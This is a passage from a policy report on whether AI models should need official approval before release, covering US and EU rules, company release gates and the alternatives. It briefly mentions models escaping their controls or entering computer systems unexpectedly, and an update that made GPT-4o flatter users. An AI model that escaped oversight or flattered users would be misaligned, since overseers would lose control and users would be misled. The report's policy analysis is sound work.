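The most recent American commitments came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding, and it leaves room for future laws.

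The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House met the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of them agreed to do:

| By | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
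| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic standards for the controls into effect and try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and ensure that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Wrong answers and flattery aren't mentioned.

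An audit also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the standard is the company's own procedure, the auditor can confirm that staff followed it but may have no reason to ask what it leaves out. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an auditor checking that month's update against the company's procedure could have found no violations.

### State laws and proposals in Congress

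The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, but California has imposed legal duties since January 2026 under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

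The Act requires developers to disclose information, but they don't need approval from the state or an auditor before release. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot gave bad advice to thousands of patients one at a time, that probably wouldn't count. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

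Two narrower Californian laws bear more directly on everyday trust in AI text. One bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. This removes a false reason to believe the advice, whether or not it is right. The other covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and may not let the chatbot talk to users without one. This is a condition of release, but the operator writes the protocol and no authority has to approve it.

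State laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, the Trump administration issued an order on overriding state AI laws, and the law firm Lathrop GPM links that order to the one of June 2026. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state laws.

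Several proposals in Congress would create federal duties. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for security testing and transparency.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that the wording of this part was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. In June the company had called for a legal process that would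 let the government block unsafe releases. The bill would create that power, but it wouldn't amount to approval regulation, because the government would bear the burden of proof.

### When a medical chatbot needs approval

Medical software shows how approval can depend on the use instead of the model. Under American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA judges that intention mainly from the maker's claims, such as its advertising and instructions. One language model could therefore end up in three different legal positions:

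| Product | Likely position in the US |
| --- | --- |
| General chatbot that users happen to ask about chest pain | Not a device |
| App that claims to tell patients whether they have pneumonia | Device, which usually needs the FDA's permission before sale |
| Tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors and shows the basis for each | May be exempt |

For a device of moderate risk, the maker usually has to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. If no similar device exists, the maker can ask the FDA to classify the new device and set conditions for it. The riskiest devices need full approval, with stronger clinical evidence. If mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm, the FDA can also ask the maker to test it with typical users. These tests are the closest existing requirement to a trial with real users that would reveal over-reliance.

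To qualify for the exemption for doctors' tools, a tool must let doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This reasoning is sound if doctors do review it. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians were much worse at resisting wrong advice when it came with a citation. A citation isn't always a full account of the basis, but the result suggests that showing evidence can increase the reliance the condition is meant to prevent.

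To handle frequent updates, the FDA also lets a maker submit a plan that describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. This suits a planned improvement in recognising pneumonia better than a general update with unexpected effects.

EU rules also depend on the maker's stated purpose. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the job. Such software will also count as high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028.

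The weakness of both systems is that users don't decide whom to trust by reading a statement of intended purpose. OpenAI says its health tool isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet people describe their symptoms to it, and it underestimated about half of the emergencies in the triage test described earlier. A company can stay outside the device rules by wording its statement carefully, even if the wording doesn't change how users rely on the answers.

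### Company release gates

Developers also have internal rules that can stop a release. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

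The same version removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked dangers and left it to rules on how the model should behave and how customers may use it. The checks before release therefore covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking and models that improve themselves, but not a chatbot that persuades voters with false claims.

In August 2026 OpenAI overhauled its controls as its models reached the Critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that this added 20% to computing costs during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) then introduced safety cases, in which the developer must argue from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular step. Missing evidence therefore counts against going ahead. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research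 to staff use and another before release.

A safety case could in principle cover over-reliance. The developer would have to argue, for example, that fewer than a stated number of users would act on a dangerous medical error, and support this with a trial. OpenAI's reviews mainly concern severe risks, such as a model escaping its controls. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over faults such as hallucination, but it did not set a threshold.

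Some internal rules now have legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company will meet California's rules on catastrophic risk and the EU's on systemic risk. California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, so a promise in that document is more binding than one in a blog post, although the developer still writes most of the promises.

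### Which problems the rules address

The table compares the rules by the problem they deal with. "Partly" means that a rule covers some cases or only certain uses.

| Rule | Duty before release | Misplaced trust | False content | Misuse | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Test and notify | No specific duty | No specific duty | Partly: manipulation and hacking | Yes |
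| EU, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Test, mostly by the provider | Partly: human oversight | Partly: stated accuracy | Little | No |
| China, public chatbots | Approval in effect | No | Partly: mostly banned content | Yes | Not the main aim |
| US executive order of June 2026 | None (voluntary testing) | No | No | Partly: hacking | Partly: hacking |
| White House Accord | None (voluntary auditors) | No | No | No specific commitment | Yes |
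| California, frontier models | Disclose | No | No | Only on a catastrophic scale | Yes |
| California, companion chatbots | Have a safety protocol | Partly: users must know it is an AI | No | Partly: encouragement of self-harm | No |
| Medical devices, US and EU | Approval for many products | Partly: tests with users | Yes, for the stated use | Little | No |
| OpenAI's own gates | Company review | Partly: sycophancy | Partly: no threshold | Yes | Yes |

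Rules for the most powerful models focus on catastrophic risk, and rules that deal with wrong answers mostly apply to particular uses. Wrong answers from a general chatbot are therefore largely outside both. A provider could comply with every binding EU and US rule on general-purpose models without checking how often its users accept wrong answers, even if they accepted four out of five, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

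## Should release require official approval?

In the EU and the United States, a company can release a general chatbot without official consent. The case for requiring consent has five premises:

1. Users can't judge the quality of an answer when they need it.
2. Warnings don't fully correct their judgement.
3. One model's errors reach many people at once.
4. Providers gain from users' trust whether or not their models deserve it.
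5. Tests can find serious faults before release.

If all five are true, users can't protect themselves and competition won't do it for them, but an authority with a veto could.

### How strong are the premises?

Experiments provide strong evidence that users judge answers poorly. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. But those readers were individuals looking at one answer at a time, whereas a hospital choosing an assistant can test it for weeks and refuse to buy it. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo on a discussion among experts in medicine, law and computing, notes that doctors and insurers provide a second safeguard against bad medicines because they can refuse to recommend or pay for them. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no doctor, insurer or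 similar intermediary to screen it for them.

Most of the warnings and other aids that researchers have tested leave much of the problem in place. This is a reason to consider other measures, but it doesn't show that approval is the right one, since approval wouldn't prevent every mistake either.

The claim about reach is true. A doctor who is wrong about a drug can harm only his own patients, but if one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users asked about that drug in a given week, a model that made the same mistake could mislead 80,000 people. However, a provider can correct its model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did within days of releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Wide reach is therefore a stronger argument for approval when the harm is quick or permanent, or when people can download the model and keep the faulty version.

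Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that companies build guardrails mainly to reduce their own liability, and that truthfulness is not an overriding requirement. But the newest models hardly ever invent references, so the paper's claim about incentives holds mainly for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, or don't notice.

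Tests can find some serious faults, as the triage test of OpenAI's health tool did, but they can easily miss rare or unexpected ones.

The case for requiring approval depends most on the premise about tests. The other four premises support liability or compulsory audits just as well as they support approval. Under an approval rule, an official has to decide from evidence that exists before release. If the tests can't reveal a fault, the official will approve the faulty model along with the sound ones, and the public will have waited for nothing. The tests must also reveal something the company wouldn't have acted on by itself, such as the flattery in OpenAI's update.

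### What a regulator needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains how medicines are approved and where language models fit that process poorly. It defines approval as a system in which tests are compulsory and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

Testing and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company needs to satisfy itself, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to behave well because it expects to bring other products to the same regulator. Most of the cost of approval comes from the tests.

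Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make this possible for medicines:

| Condition | Medicines | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something definite to approve | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new software |
| Known companies | Drug developers are few enough to supervise | The main developers are well known, but many deployers aren't |
| Measurable risks | Researchers know to look for harms such as liver damage | Some feared harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their odds |
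| Visible tests | Companies register experimental drugs, and outside scientists help to design trials | Companies run many tests internally and may not document them |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers generally won't pay for them | People can download a model or use a foreign one |

They consider enforcement and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. The lack of established signs is a much smaller obstacle when the risk is wrong answers. Nobody has a track record for models that escape human control, but doctors can agree on the right response to a severe headache, and researchers can count how often chatbot users choose it.

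A regulator could still measure the wrong thing. In some areas of medicine, the FDA approves most new drugs based on substitutes for the outcome that matters, such as whether a tumour shrinks instead of whether patients live longer. A benchmark score is a similar substitute for what happens to users, and in the Oxford medical trial it was a poor one. Regulators may also fail to imagine what could go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell point out that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

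Approving a product on the promise of later studies is also risky. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has the most power before a product reaches the market, when the company needs its consent. If a trial with users is important, the regulator should ask for the results before approving the product.

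These problems may not be permanent. American drug regulation began in 1906, when the government gained the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, but companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Over those decades, pharmacologists and statisticians improved their methods. A country that lacks good tests for AI could also start with weaker powers, although Carpenter and Ezell warn that some catastrophes might leave no chance to learn from them.

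### Approving a model or approving a use

Proposals for approval differ on what an authority should approve. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends approval at two levels. The institute reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts to compare general-purpose models with the medical devices the FDA classes as highest-risk. It concluded that the models were at least as complex and could pose equally severe risks.

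Under this plan, a regulator would have to approve a powerful model, based on outside audits, before it went on the market. For critical or high-risk uses, the agency that already oversees the field would also have to approve it. The institute also wants developers to tell the authorities about large training runs in advance. To show the resources needed, it cites Britain's civil aviation regulator, which has over 1,000 staff and revenue of £140 million.

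The AI Now memo raises more doubts about approving general models. Although the experts disagreed on some points, the memo concludes that FDA-style methods work best for a particular application, where a regulator can check whether the product is safe and effective. To approve the underlying model, a regulator would have to foresee every harm it might do in any product. The memo suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for general models. Developers should at least document their models well enough for others to evaluate the products built on them.

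The memo seems right about misplaced trust. Whether people accept a chatbot's mistakes depends on its instructions, its sources and who uses it, and the developer of the underlying model may know none of these. Requiring approval of the model itself makes more sense for dangers present in every product that uses it, such as help with hacking.

The memo also argues that a company should have to show a benefit. In the Oxford trial, chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing the right course of action. The chatbots might therefore have passed a rule that only banned giving dangerous advice more often than other sources do, but they would have failed one that required them to help.

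Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, develops the idea of approval by use into a certification process. He compares rules based on a model's computing power to an FDA that examines only a drug's ingredients. For one use at a time, such as mental health coaching, the process would work like this:

1. Experts write the kinds of message that users would send.
2. They write good answers and a scoring guide, and the certifying body sets a pass mark.
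3. The certifying body publishes some of the examples so that companies know what to expect. It keeps the rest secret and renews them, so that developers can't train a model on the test.
4. Experts mark the answers by hand. Software could later do most of the marking, with people checking its work.
5. A company that passes can show the certificate to customers, and has to apply again after a set time or a significant update.

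Pasfield does not specify who should run the scheme. The scheme would be approval regulation only if the law also barred companies from offering uncertified products for that use.

The main weakness is that no users take part, so a product could pass and still serve people badly, as the models in the Oxford trial did. The certifying body could fix this by adding a trial with users as a final step. A certificate might also encourage people to trust the product on untested questions. A user who sees that a chatbot has passed a test on diet may then ask it about drug doses.

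Current American bills mostly concern models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would also require approval before any advanced model is released. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

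### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and her co-authors propose a continuing duty for providers of both general and specialised models. It targets what they call *careless speech*: plausible, helpful and confident answers that contain subtle errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about obvious hallucinations than about small mistakes and oversimplifications, which can convince experts too and gradually degrade what a society knows.

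A provider would have to bring its model closer to reliable sources and draw on a variety of them, so that the model doesn't just repeat the claim that occurs most often in its training data. It would also have to report publicly on how it did this and consult people on contentious topics.

Such a duty fits poorly with official approval before release. Wachter and colleagues say that no single body, public or private, should be the sole judge of truth, but an official who decided whether a general chatbot was truthful enough to release would come close to that role. An authority could more easily check whether a company had followed a sound process, though that wouldn't guarantee good answers. For narrow uses, an official could identify some dangerous errors without having to define truth in general, such as an assistant telling people with a stroke to wait until morning to get help.

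### Can anyone certify a model with no fixed use?

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that models are too unlike drugs for approval to work. A drug has fixed chemical properties and bounded risks, while a model can receive a nearly endless range of inputs and fail in ways nobody has thought of. Lyons doubts that a government could certify a model as safe if its own developers can't predict or eliminate its hallucinations. He thinks a certificate would give at most a false sense of security.

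The objection is convincing against a general promise of safety, but a regulator can measure how often errors occur without predicting each one. A trial can estimate how many patients a drug will harm even though nobody knows in advance which ones. In the same way, researchers can estimate how often a health assistant underestimates an emergency without knowing why it does so. Their estimate applies only to similar cases and users, so an approval should be limited to a named use.

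Nobody in the experiments described in this report saw an official seal, so its effect on readers is unknown. It could well make them less careful. If so, the regulator should judge the product by a trial in which participants see the seal.

Lyons would rather rely on companies' own incentives. He gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills Anthropic discovered in its own tests. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could improve their defences. This shows that a company can act responsibly when a danger is dramatic and would damage its reputation, but it is weaker evidence that companies will act responsibly about faults that customers like.

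### Delay, competition and politics

Opponents also argue that approval would keep useful models from the public. Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, contrasts AI development cycles of a few months with the five to nine years American regulators take to review a new aircraft's safety.

A review of a chatbot needn't take that long. The Oxford researchers collected all their data in less than eight weeks. Users would also keep the old version during the review, so they would miss only the improvement. Still, that loss can be large. If a new version would prevent 1,000 serious mistakes a month, a three-month review would allow 3,000.

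Approval could also protect large companies from competition. Lyons notes that they can bear the cost more easily than start-ups, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal licences in 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high costs could have this effect and suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users. Lighter requirements are sensible where the main worry is how many people a model reaches, but less suitable for a small company that sells advice on drug doses, because each of its customers faces the same danger as a large company's would.

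Castro also worries that a government with a veto could use it against companies it disliked, and he mentions the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. This danger already exists without an approval law, as the government showed when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval but thinks a process set up by Congress would have advantages over the present one, because officials would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

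### When does a review pay for itself?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the dispute about delay depends on. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, which costs the public 100 if no one catches it. Each review costs 1. Review delays one sound release in five, and each delay costs 5.

Without a review, faults cost an average of 10 per release. A review adds 1 for the work and an average of 0.9 for delays (90% × 20% × 5), or 1.9 in total. It therefore has to prevent more than 1.9 of the 10, which means catching more than 19% of the faults. In general, a review pays only if

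$$c > \frac{r + (1-p)\,d\,D}{p\,L}$$

Here *c* is the share of faults the review catches, *r* is the cost of the review, *p* is the share of releases with a fault, and *L* is the cost of a fault. The review delays a share *d* of sound releases, and each delay costs *D*. The formula assumes the company can fix a fault at no cost once it is found.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

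| Change to the example | Share of faults the review must catch |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19% |
| A fault costs 1,000 | 1.9% |
| The company's own tests already remove half of the faults | 39% |
| Each delay costs 25 | 55% |
| The company withdraws faulty models quickly, so a fault costs 20 | 95% |
| Only one release in 100 has a fault | Can't pay, even if it catches all of them |

Requiring approval is easiest to justify when a fault does great damage before anyone can stop it. It may be a waste of money when a company can notice and fix a fault within days.

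Nobody knows what share of faults an official review would catch, though a review that included a trial with users would probably catch more than a review based on exam questions. Given Carpenter and Ezell's point about incentives, the benefit of a review also includes any faults companies fix because they expect it, even though no official ever finds them.

### Is approval a restraint on speech?

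In the United States, requiring approval before release could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares drug-style approval for AI models to an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it is published. Castro likewise prefers the American legal approach to defamation and fraud, under which people may publish first and can be held liable for harm afterward.

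In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who consider approval sound policy, think a carefully written law requiring it would probably survive a court challenge. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Supreme Court had not ruled on either question when they wrote.

US courts treat two kinds of prior restraint differently. A direct ban on publication is almost always illegal. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it couldn't show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, which courts can allow if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a requirement that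 the government justify any refusal.

The last safeguard creates a problem for supporters of approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers to bear the burden of proof, as drug companies do. A law could perhaps combine the two by requiring the developer to submit specified test results and the government to explain in court why those results fall short. The regulator would then lose some cases because the evidence was unclear, even though uncertainty is much of the reason for requiring approval.

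The content of the tests matters too. If a rule restricts particular topics, a court normally asks whether the government has a compelling reason and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think that a rule against instructions for biological weapons could meet this standard, since the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech that helps terrorist groups. A rule against wrong answers would be harder to defend. The government couldn't point to national security, and Mark and Scher quote a Supreme Court opinion in which the justices declined to treat all false statements as unprotected.

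Precedent is another reason to regulate particular uses. The FDA already requires permission for some software that diagnoses patients, whereas a general test of truthfulness for chatbots would be new. Mark and Scher expect slow American rule-making to be the largest obstacle to approval.

### Models that escape the rule

Castro argues that American companies would bear the burden of approval while people could still download open-weight models from abroad. This is a serious problem for rules against misuse, because a fraudster will look for a model without safeguards, and one unapproved model is enough.

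Misplaced trust is different, because the people at risk aren't trying to get around the rules. Most of them use a popular product and would keep using it after a regulator made the company improve it. Approval by use also covers models from anywhere. A hospital that needs approval for its triage assistant needs it whether the underlying model was made in California or is a Chinese one downloaded for free.

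Foreign rivals may also need approval at home, since China already requires something close to it for public chatbots. Countries do not always compete by weakening their standards. Carpenter and Ezell note that European countries once regulated medicines more loosely than the United States, then moved towards the American approach. Some observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

### Could accuracy rules make misplaced trust worse?

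*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an "accuracy paradox". As a model improves, users treat its good average record as a reason to believe each answer, so they check less and become more vulnerable to the remaining errors. Even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% could cause serious trouble in law or medicine, because users are so unlikely to spot the wrong answer.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and a review of other work, with no new experiment. It is also weaker for careful users. If people already follow about 80% of wrong answers, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a rule that cuts wrong answers by more than 20% will leave them following fewer, even if they stop checking. For careful users who follow only 40%, the cut would have to be more than 60% to guarantee an improvement.

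This calculation assumes that people ask the same questions as before. A more accurate assistant may attract more users and more dangerous questions. For example, someone who used to ask it only about recipes might start asking about chest pain. Total harm could then rise even as each answer becomes safer.

Li and colleagues want rules that also cover how a model expresses uncertainty and whether users can see what an answer is based on, but they don't want models to be less accurate. An approval test could take account of this by basing its pass mark on how many errors people act on, not on accuracy alone. A company could then pass by reducing its model's errors or by making them easier to notice.

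### What could take the place of approval?

Approval competes with several other measures, and each leaves some misplaced trust uncorrected:

| Measure | What leads to action | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Someone proves harm in court | Small or unnoticed harms rarely get there |
| Staged release | Something goes wrong among the first users | The first users may like the fault |
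| Incident reporting | Someone notices an error and reports it | People who believe a false answer don't report it |
| Outside audit | An auditor finds a problem | The company may still be free to release the model |
| Approval of high-risk uses | A company applies to offer the product | A company can describe its product as something else |

**Liability** requires a company to pay for harm after it has happened. Lyons likes it because court cases gradually show which designs injure people, and industry standards can follow. It works best when one person suffers a clear loss. Li and colleagues mention a case in which a chatbot on Air Canada's site wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. He lost a definite sum, and the message came from the company that sold him the ticket. But if a false answer cost a million people £20 each, hardly anyone would sue, even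 though the total loss would be £20 million.

Careless speech is even harder to bring to court. Under the European liability rules that lawmakers were negotiating in 2024, Wachter and colleagues found that a victim would have to prove that the company was at fault, that its fault led to the output and that the output caused the damage. Fault is difficult to prove when the company has no duty to make its model truthful. A legal duty like the one Wachter and colleagues propose would make fault easier to prove, but not the other two points.

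They see more promise in a German case about Google's autocomplete. The head of a food supplement company found that Google suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. He lost in two courts before Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2013 that the suggestions infringed his rights. The court accepted that users expect such suggestions to mean something, even though the suggestions reflect what other people have searched for. Google didn't have to filter everything in advance, but once someone had told it about a violation, it had to prevent similar ones. The same rule for chatbots would help people whom a model defames, but it would do less for someone who believed a wrong answer about medicine, because the duty begins only when somebody notices the mistake and reports it.

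**Staged release** resembles the testing of medicines, which companies try on small groups before larger ones, except that a regulator watches each stage for medicines. Using the numbers above, suppose a company first releases a model to 1% of its users and notices half of the faults then. Each fault noticed then costs 1 instead of 100, so faults cost about 5 per release on average. An official review that caught half of the faults would also leave faults costing 5, but the reviews and delays would add 1.9. Staged release is therefore better if the company notices as many faults as an official would.

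Staged release may not reveal harms, as OpenAI's small user trial in April 2025 showed. An authority could require companies to measure specified harms at each stage, for example by tracking how often users act on planted errors. Staged release is also impossible for open-weight models once anyone can download them, and it is a poor choice when even a few failures would be intolerable.

**Incident reporting** can reveal faults that testers did not anticipate. The FDA has a central register of harm from medical products, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants developers and deployers of AI to report near misses as well. Reports can then become new test cases. But a register misses errors that nobody recognises, and it is little help in estimating how common an error is unless the authority also knows how many people used the product. Carpenter and Ezell expect a good system to take considerable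 time to build, since medicine has had decades to develop its own.

**Outside audits** let someone other than the company look for problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that in other industries, independent evaluations have consistently proved better than companies' own. It wants companies to pay fees to a regulator, which would hire the auditors so that they don't fear losing a customer. But the AI Now memo warns that fees can make the regulator dependent on the companies. The FDA has to present its budget regularly to the companies that pay for its reviews, which gives them influence over the agency.

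American lawmakers have considered combining these measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one bill would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. By mid-September, none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives.

**Approval limited to high-risk uses** can be combined with all of these, just as drug approval is combined with lawsuits and reports of side effects. It avoids the worst problems of approving general models because the regulator knows what the product is for and can test it with people like its future users. It makes the most sense where a wrong answer can injure someone before anyone notices the error, as in triage or advice on drug doses.

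Its weakness is that general chatbots can escape it, as they escape current medical device rules, which depend on the purpose a company states. A law could instead be based on actual use. If a provider's own figures showed that millions of people were asking for medical advice, its chatbot would have to pass a trial for that use or stop giving such advice. Providers can produce such figures, as OpenAI did when it estimated how many of its users talk about suicide. Regulators would need to set the pass mark carefully, because some of those people have no doctor to ask, and a refusal could leave them worse off than an imperfect answer.
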